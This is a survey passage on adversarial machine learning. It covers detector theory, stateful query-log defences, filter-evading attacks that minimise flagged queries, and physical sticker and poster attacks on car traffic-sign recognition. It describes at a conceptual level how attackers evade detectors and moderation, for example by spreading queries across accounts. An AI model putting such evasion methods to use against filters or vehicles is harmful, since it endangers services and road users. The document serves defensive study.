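This classifier always gives the right answer. In step 1, *x′* is within ε of *x*, so if the detector accepts *x′*, its label must be *y*. In step 2, the search always finds a point, because *x* is within ε/2 of *x′* and the detector accepts *x*. Any point the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from *x*, and the detector accepts it, so its label must also be *y*.

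Suppose an image has one pixel of brightness 0.50 and the label "cat", and a detector is robust to brightness changes of up to 0.10. Every brightness from 0.40 to 0.60 then gives either "cat" or a rejection. An attacker changes the pixel to 0.55, which the detector rejects. The classifier searches from 0.50 to 0.60 and finds that the detector accepts 0.58, where the label must be "cat" because 0.58 is within 0.10 of the original brightness.

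The search in step 2 is far too slow for real images, so this classifier is impractical, but the theorem is useful for checking published claims. For example, a detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would imply a slow classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, where the best known classifier trained without outside data reached about 79%.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. The results for twelve of them implied classifiers far better than any known at the time, though none of the papers had claimed such a breakthrough. One reported 75% at a Euclidean distance of 2.9, but the best classifier at half that distance reached only 30%. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks. Another had been tested against an adaptive attack on MNIST, but the distance bound was larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of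 a different digit, so an attacker could have swapped one image for the other.

The check can't prove a claim false, because a slow classifier might be more robust than a fast one. Tramèr thinks this unlikely to explain the results. The evidence so far suggests that a lack of training data limits robustness more than a lack of computing power, and the construction uses no extra data. The theorem also works in reverse, turning a classifier robust at ε/2 into a slow detector robust at ε. So a reject option may still help, but only by about a factor of two in distance.

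The theorem applies to other detectors only if the distance used to measure an attack obeys the triangle inequality. The largest change to a sound clip does, but the usual measure for a sticker placed on an image, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not. The theorem also concerns every possible error, so an adaptive test with only targeted attacks, such as *WaveGuard*'s, doesn't measure the error rate used in the theorem.

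Its definitions also treat the detector as a function of the input alone. But a detector could use other information too. A bank's detector might compare a call with the customer's older calls, or a service's detector might check the query log. Applying the construction to such a detector would at most produce a classifier that needs the same extra information. That would be unsurprising, and we would learn little from it about what is possible from the input alone.

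### The chip's power use and prime numbers

*AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) uses a new signal for detection, the power a small chip draws while it runs a neural network. The defender owns the device but has licensed the model as a sealed program, so they can't inspect the model's internals. They need only a resistor on the power line to measure the power draw.

The idea is that an attacked image activates the network in unusual ways, which slightly changes the chip's power use. In a first experiment, single measurements of a genuine and an attacked image looked almost the same, and a clear difference appeared only after the researchers averaged 150 measurements of each type. An attacker usually submits an altered input only once, so the finished detector uses a statistical test to compare an input's power signature with a baseline from genuine inputs.

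Across 318,400 inputs, AdvScan missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms, a far better result than any of the audio detectors achieved. The attacks came from three standard algorithms, including the fast gradient sign method. These algorithms are designed to fool the model without regard to power use, so the figures should be compared with Carlini and Wagner's results for attackers unaware of the detector. The paper's threat model allows the attacker to know the sealed model's parameters, but knowing them is different from designing an attack to evade the detector.

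Apart from measurement noise, power use depends only on the input and the model. It doesn't give the defender outside information as a query log does, so Tramèr's argument probably still applies. An attacker might find it hard to calculate how a pixel affects the power signature, which would give the defender a practical advantage but not a guarantee.

Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) aim for guarantees in *Provable Adversarial Detection*. Their detector makes a second version of each image by rounding every pixel to a nearby prime number. For example, a brightness of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, and a secret bit decides between them. The detector then compares the image's neighbours in two spaces, one based on the classifier's internal features and the other on the rounded pixels. An attack should move the image towards the wrong class in the feature space but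 have less effect in the rounded-pixel space.

Kaul and colleagues prove that this produces a measurable mismatch, under assumptions about the spread of the data and the gaps between primes. They also tested the detector against adaptive attackers and report consistently strong detection. Keeping the bits secret is legitimate even under Kerckhoffs' principle, which lets a defender hide a key but not the method. The guarantees hold only if the assumptions do. A detector that caught every misleading change up to 8/255 would also imply that a slow classifier robust at 4/255 exists, so a claim of such detection deserves as much scrutiny as a claim of that robustness.

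### Attackers and defenders with limited computing power

Tramèr's theorem limits the size of the change to an input but ignores computing time. His reduction doesn't apply to the setting in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2026), where the attacker may send any inputs but both sides have limited computing power. The defender answers each input and may flag it. An attack counts as detected if the defender flags inputs at a noticeably different rate than it flags natural ones, which is a weaker requirement than judging each input correctly.

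For classification, they prove that every task a modest amount of computing can learn has at least one of two things:

- a single attack that fools every defender with much less computing power, without noticeably changing how often they flag inputs, or
- a fixed model with a flagging rule that withstands every attacker with much less computing power. Each such attacker either fails to cause many errors or changes the flag rate.

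"Much less" means less than roughly the square root, so if one side can perform a trillion operations, the other can perform fewer than about a million. The proof models the contest as a zero-sum game. Such a game always has a value, and the side favoured by that value can get close to its best result by choosing at random among a few strategies.

The theorem doesn't establish which outcome holds for a given task, and its guarantees are weak in practice. With one choice of constants, the defence limits an attacker to a 25% error rate unless the flag rate changes by at least 0.005 percentage points. Detecting a change that small would typically take millions of inputs.

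The result depends on each input having one correct label, because the defence flags disagreements between two answers. In generative tasks, such as writing text, two different answers can both be right. Under cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues construct a generative task that has neither a universal attack nor a fixed defence when the gap in computing power is slightly smaller than the square root.

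In this task, each correct answer is a later stage of a long calculation that has no shortcut. An attacker can feed a fixed model its own answers until they reach a stage from which the model can't continue. The attacker then encrypts the question about that stage so that it looks like any other, and the flagging rule can't detect it. A defender who can compute after seeing the question can carry out the missing steps and answer correctly. The paper proves that, on this task, computing after the input arrives protects against attacks that no fixed model and flagging rule trained with the same amount of computation can withstand.

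The task is artificial, and it remains open whether every learnable generative task has an attack or a fixed defence at a larger gap. Experiments on extra computation give mixed results. Gluch and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which reasoning models often resisted attacks better when they had more time to compute. They also cite a 2022 evaluation of image defences that do extra work on each input. Once the attackers adapted, none of these defences improved on fixed ones, and all required more computation.

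## Online services that keep a log of queries

A log of earlier queries can reveal an attack that a detector checking each input separately would miss, as with the hypothetical bank caller's 4,000 nearly identical clips.

### Why the queries resemble one another

A black-box attacker has to find out by trial how the model responds to changes in the input. Take the four-pixel image from earlier, which the crude classifier labeled "cat" as long as the second pixel was at least 0.25 brighter than the first. The attacker doesn't know this rule, so they try different values for the first pixel, which starts at 0.20. A value of 0.30 gives "dog", 0.25 gives "cat", 0.275 gives "dog", and 0.2625 gives "dog". From four queries that differ by at most 0.05 in one pixel, the attacker has learned that the label changes when that pixel is raised by somewhere between 0.05 and 0.0625.

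A photograph has thousands of values, so real attacks change many at once. Some attackers send many slightly altered copies of an image and estimate the gradient from the model's answers. Others start with an image that already gets the wrong label and move along the boundary between two labels towards the original image. Both methods need small steps, because each answer shows only how the model behaves near the image the attacker sent.

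Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed looking for this pattern with a stateful defence, which keeps a record of earlier queries. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, describe the design that such defences share. A feature extractor reduces each query to a short description, and a store keeps these descriptions. A similarity procedure compares each new query with the stored descriptions. If the similarity passes a threshold, the service acts against the query or the account.

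### A store for each account or one for everybody

The best-known alternative to the 2019 defence is Blacklight (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020), which differs from it in every part of the design.

| | Chen, Carlini and Wagner | Blacklight |
|---|---|---|
| Feature extractor | A neural network that gives similar images similar descriptions | 50 hashes of short runs of pixels |
| Store | One for each account | One for the whole service |
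| Threshold | Average distance to the 50 nearest earlier queries | More than 25 hashes in common with any earlier query |
| Action | Ban the account | Refuse the query |

Chen, Carlini and Wagner avoided raw pixel distances because a slight shift or rotation can inflate them, and because storing whole images would take up space and put users' privacy at risk. They set the detection threshold so that randomly ordered training images would trigger a false alarm 0.1% of the time.

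In tests on CIFAR-10 photographs, two existing attacks always succeeded eventually, but one set off 288 alarms on average and the other 6,377. The attacker loses an account with each alarm, so even the attack that set off fewer needed almost 300 accounts for a single adversarial example. Attackers who randomly transformed each query to hide its similarity to the others still set off at least a hundred alarms on average.

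The two attacks needed about 14,700 and 325,200 queries, and both set off an alarm roughly every 51 queries. This is about as early as the defence can detect them, because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and deletes the account's stored queries after an alarm. Each new account still gave the attacker about 50 queries before an alarm.

Li, Shan and colleagues assume that attackers can easily get more accounts, so their defense, Blacklight, compares queries from all users and refuses the suspicious ones. Refusing a query also harms an innocent user less than a ban would.

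A hash function turns data into a string that nobody can practically turn back into the data. Blacklight first rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that most tiny changes disappear. It then hashes every run of 20 neighbouring values, together with a secret random number, and keeps 50 of the hashes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so it has 3,053 overlapping runs. Changing one value enough to survive the rounding alters at most 20 of those runs, and on average about 0.33 of the 50 stored hashes. An attacker has to change an image in many places before the match fails, and without the secret number can't calculate which hashes Blacklight will keep.

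In tests with five attacks on four image collections, Blacklight detected four of the attacks after an average of two to seven queries. The fifth took between 19 and 48 queries to detect. When Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

Li, Shan and colleagues also ran the 2019 defence on the same attacks. It caught less than 2% of the attack queries, but it can raise at most one alarm every 51 queries, so it could not have caught more than about 2%. Between 78% and 100% of the attacks succeeded, and the original paper had also reported that every attack eventually succeeded. The two papers disagree about whether an attacker will pay for hundreds of accounts.

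A shared store fills up quickly, so Blacklight empties it at regular intervals, such as once a day. An attacker could stop at each refusal and continue after the next reset. With daily resets, the fastest of the five attacks would take about three years this way.

### Attackers who adapt to the refusals

Feng and colleagues found that these results depended on attackers who didn't adapt well. A refusal gives the attacker information about how similar queries can be before the defence refuses them, and an attacker who uses it can often still succeed.

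Standard attacks on Blacklight succeeded 0% of the time in their tests too. Adaptive versions of six attacks succeeded between 38% and 100% of the time, depending on the attack and the image collection. The researchers also tested PIHA, a similar defence that uses a different kind of hash. Against each defence, at least one adaptive attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on each of three image collections.

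Commercial services typically charge $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, so the extra queries added only from under $1 to about $18 to the cost of an adversarial example.

Standard attacks, not adapted to the 2019 defence, succeeded against it at least 98% of the time with between 2 and 21 accounts. One of them, the Boundary attack, needed 14 accounts, compared with 288 alarms in the original paper. The difference is mostly because Feng's version had an easier goal. It could cause any wrong answer, under a different norm, and took 680 queries, while the original test required a particular wrong answer and took about 14,700.

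Tightening Blacklight's threshold raised its false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every adaptive attack in that test still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Running Blacklight and PIHA together didn't stop the attacks. Feng and colleagues also considered returning random labels instead of refusals so that attackers would learn less, but then someone who sent the same unaltered photograph twice could get a wrong answer the second time.

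### A limit on catching similar queries

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) proves that tightening the threshold involves a trade-off between detecting attacks and avoiding false alarms. In the simplest version of the argument, the defence raises an alarm when the Euclidean distance between two queries is less than *t*.

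Suppose that two unrelated natural images are *M* apart on average. At most a share *M*/*t* of pairs can then be *t* or more apart, since otherwise the average would exceed *M*. So at least 1 − *M*/*t* of the pairs set off a false alarm. If the service tolerates a false positive rate of *a*, the threshold must satisfy

*t* ≤ *M* / (1 − *a*).

An attacker who adds a random change δ to an earlier query escapes whenever δ is longer than *t*. Therefore

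detection rate ≤ probability that ‖δ‖₂ ≤ *M* / (1 − *a*).

The full theorem multiplies the right-hand limit by a factor that accounts for how unevenly the feature extractor stretches distances. The limit on detection falls when the service allows fewer false alarms, when natural images lie closer together, or when the attacker's queries are more spread out.

The bound is a fairly weak guide to real systems. Suppose *M* is 15 for images with 3,072 values. Tolerating 1% false positives instead of 0.1% raises the largest allowed threshold only from 15.02 to 15.15. A random change with a standard deviation of 0.05 per value has a length of about 2.8, so the theorem allows nearly perfect detection of it. The bound restricts detection only when the attacker's queries are about as far apart as unrelated photographs.

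Hooda and colleagues measured false positives for Blacklight and PIHA at different thresholds, using up to a million images. Catching more attack queries always meant more false alarms, and wider spacing between the attacker's queries made the trade-off worse. On larger images, both defences already performed poorly once the standard deviation exceeded 0.01.

### Harmless queries that look alike

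These false positive rates come from collections of mostly unrelated photographs. But a security camera may send thousands of pictures of the same car park, and a phone owner may upload ten shots of one birthday cake. If all users share one store of queries, two strangers' uploads of the same popular picture would also match.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, tested Blacklight on sequences of 50 queries. With its recommended settings for CIFAR-10, Blacklight flagged all 100 attack sequences, but also all 100 sequences of camera stills. With the settings for ImageNet, it flagged all 100 attacks and 96 of the still sequences. When the researchers tuned Blacklight for overall accuracy, the false alarms disappeared, but it caught only 53 and 41 of the attacks.

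Two groups have tried to separate attacks from harmless repetition by examining the whole sequence of queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new query to the most similar earlier one and adds up the similarities within each linked group. An adaptive attacker can stay below Blacklight's 50% threshold by limiting each query to 40% of its hashes in common with any earlier one, but 200 such queries still add up to about 80. Two nearly identical holiday photographs, with 90% of their hashes in common, add up to only 0.9.

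A long video could also reach a high total, so a small neural network then classifies the group by its shape. Attack queries tend to cluster around one image, move a step, and cluster again, while harmless images group more randomly. On frames from 100 face videos, this method had a false positive rate of 0.23%, compared with 31.68% for Blacklight and 23.66% for PIHA.

It also reduced the average success rate of the adaptive attacks to 4.08%, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. The attackers could adjust to the new defence's refusals, but their method was developed for defences that compare individual queries. Nobody in this test designed an attack to disguise the shape of the group of queries. The defence also needs about 20 queries to recognise an attack, and its worst results, attack success rates of 18% and 20%, came from attacks that sometimes finished within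 ten.

Lee and colleagues use the order of the answers instead. They first group similar queries, then track the model's confidence in the label it gave the first query in each group. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the confidence tends to drift over time. For camera stills, it should mostly vary irregularly. A standard statistical test checks whether the values depend on earlier ones. In the sequence test, this method caught all 100 attacks on each image collection and raised no false alarms on the stills.

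That is a much better result than Blacklight's, although a camera filming a slow change, such as nightfall, might also produce a drift. The evidence on adaptive attacks is weaker. None succeeded within 50,000 queries, but none succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 in the same experiment either. Feng's versions of the same two attacks had beaten Blacklight on that dataset 82% and 98% of the time. The adaptive attacks in the 2026 test may therefore have been weaker, or the different model and settings may have made success harder.

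### Queries that the model labels as bad

A service may not need to compare queries at all. If its model labels an upload as pornography, the service can simply count how often that happens to each user. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, call these flagged queries and argue that researchers had been measuring the wrong cost. Earlier papers counted all queries equally, but a flagged query can get an account suspended, while an ordinary holiday picture has almost no consequences. They propose

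cost = *Q*_total × *c*₀ + *Q*_flagged × *c*_flagged,

where *Q*_total counts all queries, including flagged ones, *c*₀ is the base cost of any query, and *c*_flagged is the extra cost of a flag.

The researchers measured existing attacks on an ImageNet classifier. ImageNet has no forbidden content, so they treated each image's original label as the bad one. The table shows the median number of queries needed to reach a fixed perturbation size, which was 10 for the L2 norm and 8/255 for L∞.

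| Attack | Norm | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | L2 | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary | L2 | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | L2 | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | L2 | 1,752 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump | L∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| RayS | L∞ | 328 | 244 |

At least half of the queries in every attack were flagged, because the attacks look for the boundary between "blocked" and "allowed" by repeatedly testing points on both sides.

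The paper's title refers to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. In a building with 1,000 floors, repeatedly halving the range takes about ten drops and breaks about five eggs. Climbing one floor at a time can take 1,000 drops but breaks only one egg. A flagged query corresponds to a broken egg, so an attacker can approach the boundary in small steps from the allowed side, sending many more harmless-looking queries to avoid a few flagged ones.

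Debenedetti and colleagues used this principle to rebuild several attacks, reducing flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The largest reduction was for OPT, the least efficient attack in the table. The new version still needed 686 flagged queries, and the ordinary HopSkipJump needed only 1.4 times as many.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the price of a flag. HopSkipJump with the L2 norm needs 953 flagged and 799 unflagged queries. Suppose a quieter version cuts the flagged ones by a factor of 1.5 and multiplies the unflagged ones by 350, roughly the smallest increase that the paper reports for its L2 attacks. The attacker then sends about 635 flagged queries, a saving of 318, and 279,650 unflagged ones. The total rises by about 278,500, so the attacker gains only if

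318 × *c*_flagged > 278,500 × *c*₀.

For the attacker to break even, a flagged query would have to cost roughly 900 times as much as a normal one. On ImageNet, the source of the 953 flagged and 799 normal queries, flagged queries fell by a factor of 1.56 and normal queries rose by a factor of about 1,419. With those figures, the break-even ratio is closer to 3,300.

To estimate how much worse a flagged query is for an attacker than a normal one, the researchers looked at published moderation rules. Meta restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but allowed albums of up to 1,000 photographs. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day. From these figures, the researchers guess that a flagged query is 1,000 to 10,000 times worse. The stealthy version of HopSkipJump might therefore have a slight advantage over the original on some platforms.

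The quiet version of RayS offers a much better trade-off. The researchers tested it on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 ImageNet pictures that another classifier had labelled as unsafe with high confidence. The original attack needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, while the quiet version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. It avoids 93 flags by making 86 more queries, so it is worthwhile even if a flag is no worse for the attacker than an extra query. If each account were allowed seven violations, the attacker would need about 12 accounts instead of 25. The perturbations were noticeable, at 32/255, but they preserved the content, which is enough for someone uploading forbidden pictures.

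The commercial detector did not penalise flagged queries, so the researchers calculated the number of accounts rather than observing it. Their metric also leaves out defences that detect similar queries. Approaching a boundary in tiny steps produces long runs of nearly identical images, which Blacklight is designed to detect. Keeping flags low would therefore presumably set off more similarity alarms, and spacing queries widely to avoid those alarms may lead to more flags. A service that used both checks might be considerably harder to attack than either set of results suggests, but none of these papers tested the combination.

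### Attacks that leave little or nothing in the log

An attacker who prepares an adversarial example on another model and sends only the finished input leaves no sequence of queries for the service to detect. Chen, Carlini and Wagner state that their defence can't detect such attacks by definition, and suggest combining it with a model trained to resist them. Debenedetti and colleagues call these attacks perfectly stealthy but note that they succeed less often, because the attacker hasn't fitted them to the target.

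The attacker can improve the substitute model by training it on the target's answers, as Devil's Whisper did. That training leaves traces in the log, and an attacker who copies a content filter needs some examples that the filter blocks. Hooda and colleagues mention SEAT, a stateful defence against model copying that forced attackers to use as many as 65 accounts to copy one model.

Spreading queries over many accounts defeats a query store kept separately for each account. It doesn't defeat a store shared across accounts, but it weakens any penalty aimed at a single account, such as a ban or a limit on violations. Chen, Carlini and Wagner assume that opening an account takes real expense or effort, for example because it requires a valid credit card or phone number, while Li, Zhang and colleagues assume that switching accounts takes almost none. If switching is that easy, a flag that only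 leads to a ban barely hinders the attacker, who may as well use whichever attack needs the fewest queries in total.

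## Traffic sign recognition in commercial cars

A query log helps a service because the attacker has to query it repeatedly. Someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign can leave, but the sticker still has to work on a long series of images as a car approaches and films the sign from decreasing distances. If the car's software retains a sign it recognised a moment ago, one clear view can defeat the attack.

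### Attacks on a sign by the road

Traffic sign recognition software searches camera images for signs and usually shows the result on the dashboard. A hiding attack makes the software miss a real sign, while a fake-sign attack makes it report a sign that isn't there, for example because a roadside poster contains the right pattern.

The attacker can't set pixel values, so they have to put something in front of the camera. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, a paper about a defence for self-driving cars, write the resulting image as

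*x′* = *M* · *A*(*P*) + (1 − *M*) · *x*.

Here *P* is the printed patch, *A* resizes and tilts it to match the camera's view, and *M* is 1 for pixels the patch covers and 0 elsewhere. The attacker can't predict *A* exactly, so they usually generate many random sizes, angles and lighting conditions, then search for a patch that works well on average.

Physical attacks typically need much larger changes than digital ones, because the pattern has to survive distance, changing light and the camera itself, according to *The Outline of Deception* (2025). That paper credits a method called RP2, which used printed black-and-white stickers, as the first such attack on sign classifiers. Other attackers have used shadows, light and even leaves, as *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) describes. Drivers can see all of these, but will probably take them for graffiti or dirt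 and read the sign correctly. (Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could also simply knock the sign over.)

### Two successes in thirty

Almost all earlier studies tested these attacks on research models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested them on four car models from leading US brands. The researchers chose three published hiding attacks, RP2 (2017), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022), because each had already worked in the physical world against models other than those used to create it. They couldn't inspect the cars' software, so they generated the stickers using two research detectors and hoped the stickers would also work on the cars.

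The researchers then drove each car towards the altered signs and watched its display. An attack failed if the car showed the correct sign. Attacks succeeded in only 2 of the 30 combinations of car, sign type, attack and research detector (6.67%), compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE's designers had reported success against a commercial car, but this did not generalise to the cars in this study.

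The older papers' percentages mostly count camera frames in which a model missed the sign, while those from Wang and colleagues count whole drives toward a sign in which the car never displayed it.

The tests were also small. The researchers ran each combination three times, at 5 mph, in a parking structure. An attack that works half the time will fail three runs in a row one time in eight, so a few of the 28 failed combinations may involve a usable attack, though it is very unlikely that most of them do.

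The researchers informed the manufacturers but did not publicly identify the affected cars. They published a list of five models, one of which they had not tested. Withholding the names of the affected cars protects drivers, but it prevents others from repeating the tests on the same cars or checking whether a software update changed the result. None of the manufacturers seems to have responded publicly, and they have little reason to while the affected cars remain unidentified.

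### A stop sign remembered for a minute

Wang and colleagues found a possible explanation for the low success rate. They showed a car a stop sign for one second, hid it, and waited 60 seconds. The sign was still on the car's display. Three of the four cars stored a sign's type and location until they had passed it, which the researchers call spatial memorization.

The manufacturers presumably added this memory for ordinary driving, so that the system retains a detected stop sign when a lorry blocks the view. It also makes hiding attacks harder, because the attacker has to prevent every detection from the moment the sign comes into range.

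Memory has the opposite effect on a fake sign. If the software recognises the fake once, the car keeps it in memory, even if the software classifies every later frame correctly. In a statement from UC Irvine (2025), the study's lead author, Ningfei Wang, says that memory makes it "much easier than we expected" to fake a stop sign.

Adding a control can't help the attacker if the control only raises alarms. Memory of earlier detections can help the attacker because it also changes the system's answer. An old detection can override the current one, which can make a brief error last.

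### Two measures of success

Wang and colleagues calculate the effect of memory by dividing the approach to a sign into stretches. If the car can recognise the sign from a distance *d*, drives at speed *v*, and needs time *t* to store a sign, then each stretch is *vt* long and there are *m* = *d*/(*vt*) of them. The car has one chance to store the sign in each stretch.

Let *h*ᵢ be the hiding attack's success rate in stretch *i*. The attack has to succeed in every stretch, so

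hiding success = *h*₁ × *h*₂ × … × *h*ₘ.

Let *a*ᵢ be the fake sign's success rate in stretch *i*. It fails only if it fails in every stretch, so

fake-sign success = 1 − (1 − *a*₁) × (1 − *a*₂) × … × (1 − *a*ₘ).

If an attack has an independent 50% chance of working in each of five stretches, hiding a sign in all five succeeds 0.5⁵ = 3.1% of the time, while making a fake sign appear in at least one succeeds 96.9% of the time. Averaging over all frames would give 50% for both.

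The average also doesn't show where the attack works. If both attacks always fail in the first of two stretches and always succeed in the second, the average is again 50%, but over the two stretches together, hiding now never succeeds and the fake sign always does.

The researchers used the first formula to recalculate the success of the three hiding attacks in white-box tests on research models.

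| Attack | Average over frames | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Four to six equally difficult stretches would produce drops of about this size. These drops were calculated for research models with an assumed memory, so they don't measure how any of the cars behaved.

The new measures also change which attack designs look worthwhile. One design choice seemed to add more than 20 percentage points to an attack's success when the researchers averaged over frames, but only about 1 point when they included memory. An attacker who knows about the memory should improve the worst stretch, even if the average falls. An attack that succeeds 100% of the time in four stretches and 0% in the fifth averages 80% but never hides the sign, while one with a steady 70% across all five hides it about 17% of the time.

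Both formulas assume that success in one stretch doesn't affect the chance of success in the next. This is doubtful, because the same light falls on the same sticker throughout the approach. If the five stretches at 50% always succeeded or failed together, both attacks would succeed half the time.

The car's speed also affects how often a sticker hides a sign. Suppose a car can recognise a sign from 30 metres and needs half a second to store it, and a sticker has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each stretch of road the car covers in that time. At 5 mph the approach contains about 27 stretches, and the sign stays hidden throughout about 6% of the time. At 30 mph there are only four full stretches, and the sign stays hidden 66% of the time. These figures assume that the stretches are independent, which is especially doubtful for 27 very short ones, so the real difference is probably smaller.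 Still, a slow test gives a car with memory more chances to recognise the sign, so results at 5 mph may understate the danger at normal speeds.

### What memory doesn't explain

Wang and colleagues used the same formula to estimate how well the older hiding attacks transfer between research models, and got a success rate of around 13%. At that rate, about four of 30 tests would succeed, and with so few tests, the difference between two successes and four could be chance. So the overall count is consistent with memory being a major cause.

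The results for individual cars fit this explanation less well. The one car without memory resisted every attack, and both successful attacks were on a car with memory. If memory were the main obstacle, the car without it should have been the easiest target.

The stickers may not have fooled that car's detector, which could differ a lot from the two research models. The scoring may also have contributed to the result. A run counted against the attacker if the car displayed the correct sign. If a brief display was enough, the attacker had to hide the sign throughout the approach, because the observer in the car would remember the display even if the car did not retain the sign.

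In a car that remembers the signs it detects, an attack can fail either because the sticker had no effect or because it worked in most frames and failed in one. A frame-by-frame record of the detector's output would distinguish these cases, but a dashboard shows only the final result.

### Fake signs on real cars

The 30 combinations covered only hiding attacks, so the prediction about fake signs still had to be tested on real cars. Two members of the same team took part in such a test later that year, reported in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used an image generator to make posters that look like street art or advertising but that detectors classify as a sign the attacker has chosen.

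Researchers drove two commercial cars past 60-centimetre posters, ten times for each scenario. Someone in the back seat watched the display for a false 5 km/h speed limit or "Children Crossing" sign. After every run, they drove away from the site and made sure the car had cleared its memory, so that one success would not be counted several times. The attack succeeded 97% of the time.

This fits the prediction that faking signs is easier than hiding real ones, but it doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the attack was much newer than the three hiding attacks and imitated different signs from the ones they hid. A better comparison would use one technique both to hide and to fake the same sign on the same car.

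In separate outdoor recordings, a research detector detected a false stop sign in 85.4% of frames on a sunny day and 47.8% at night. Ma and colleagues write that memory can raise the night figure to 100% for a whole approach, but they did not test this on a car at night. With five independent stretches at 47.8%, the formula gives 96%. It gives 100% only if the attack always works in at least one stretch. This is plausible at close range, because the night-time failures were mostly at longer distances.

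They also asked 121 people about the images. 21% thought the posters showed a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one, and 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life. Most participants therefore found the posters somewhat odd, but a driver who passes an odd poster has no particular reason to expect the car to react to it.

### From the dashboard to the brakes

A sign on the display doesn't necessarily change how a car drives. Ma and colleagues also tested four attacks on a complete driving system in a simulator. Their own false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while the three older attacks never did. They think this was mainly because the simulated car recognised the older attacks only at close range, too late to affect its decision.

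So the fake-sign formula overstates the attacker's success if success means making the car brake. One detection may be enough to display a stop sign on the dashboard, but it must come early enough for the car to brake.

Hiding attacks can lose their effect in a complete driving system as well. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an earlier study in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection could still have no effect on a system that included tracking, planning and control.

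*Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel et al., 2026) examines how long an error has to last. The researchers hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia and put the picture on the T-shirts of simulated pedestrians. The driving agent used a language model to describe the scene, so they could count how often it reported a stop sign.

A single pedestrian with the pattern, standing still, raised the average number of stop-sign reports from 10.1 to 18.2 per run, but the car never stopped. It also did not stop when two pedestrians stood still, each wearing half of a larger pattern. When they walked alongside the car and stayed in the camera's view, it stopped in five of ten runs.

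The evidence that movement matters is strong. Across all seven clothing variants with two pedestrians, the car stopped in 19 of 70 runs when the pedestrians walked and in none of 70 when they stood still. The evidence that the hidden pattern matters is much weaker. The pattern stopped the car in five of ten runs, but an ordinary picture of a camellia did so in three of ten, and plain T-shirts in one of ten. With so few runs, the difference between five and three could easily be chance.

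These experiments count only a full stop. *AD$^2$* (2026) considers attackers who want to disrupt normal driving in any way, which may require a less persistent error.

### When to trust an earlier detection

A manufacturer could make fake signs less likely to work by requiring detections in several stretches before the car stores a sign. Like raising a detector's threshold, this would also make real signs easier to hide. In the example with five stretches and a 50% rate in each, requiring two detections lowers the fake sign's success rate from 97% to 81% and raises the hiding attack's from 3% to 19%. If the car requires three, both attacks succeed half the time.

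AdROD uses earlier detections to decide when to run additional detectors. Its main defence generates ten slightly different versions of the detector from random numbers and combines their results. An attacker may know the method but not the numbers. Running all ten continuously cut the frame rate on one small onboard computer from 66.9 to 5.4 frames per second. A second mode saves computation by running a single detector most of the time while a tracking program follows each object. If an object suddenly disappears, the program treats this as a possible attack and switches on the other detectors.

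Wu and colleagues report that this mode is fast enough for a car to stop safely at a stop sign with adversarial patches on it. It should help most when the car has detected the sign at least once, because a sign hidden from the first frame onward never registers as having disappeared. Their threat model covers only attacks on real objects, so it leaves out fake signs, where stored detections can help the attacker.

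### Maps and other sensors

A map can supply information recorded before the car's camera came within range. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that detailed maps give the planning software the positions of fixed features such as road edges and pedestrian crossings. If a map also lists stop signs, the car can detect when an expected sign is missing or an unexpected one appears. Temporary signs at roadworks would cause false alarms because they are not on the map.

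The protection a map gives depends on where it came from. Some cars build maps from their own sensors as they drive, and the same paper describes physical attacks on this process. A map prepared in advance is a more independent check, though it may be out of date.

Distance sensors may reveal that a supposed stop sign is at the wrong height or moving along the pavement, but they usually can't confirm what is printed on it. They can also be attacked. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how black-and-white stripes can make a camera-based system misjudge the distance to an obstacle. An attacker who can put up one poster can probably put up another, so a second sensor is most useful if printed patterns don't affect it.

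## Phishing pages and malware

A phishing page imitates a real website, usually to collect passwords or card numbers. It has to get past an automatic filter, such as the one in the victim's browser, and then deceive the person who reads it. Malware, software designed to do harm, also has to get past automatic filters, but after that it only has to run, and the victim may never look at the file.

### What readers notice

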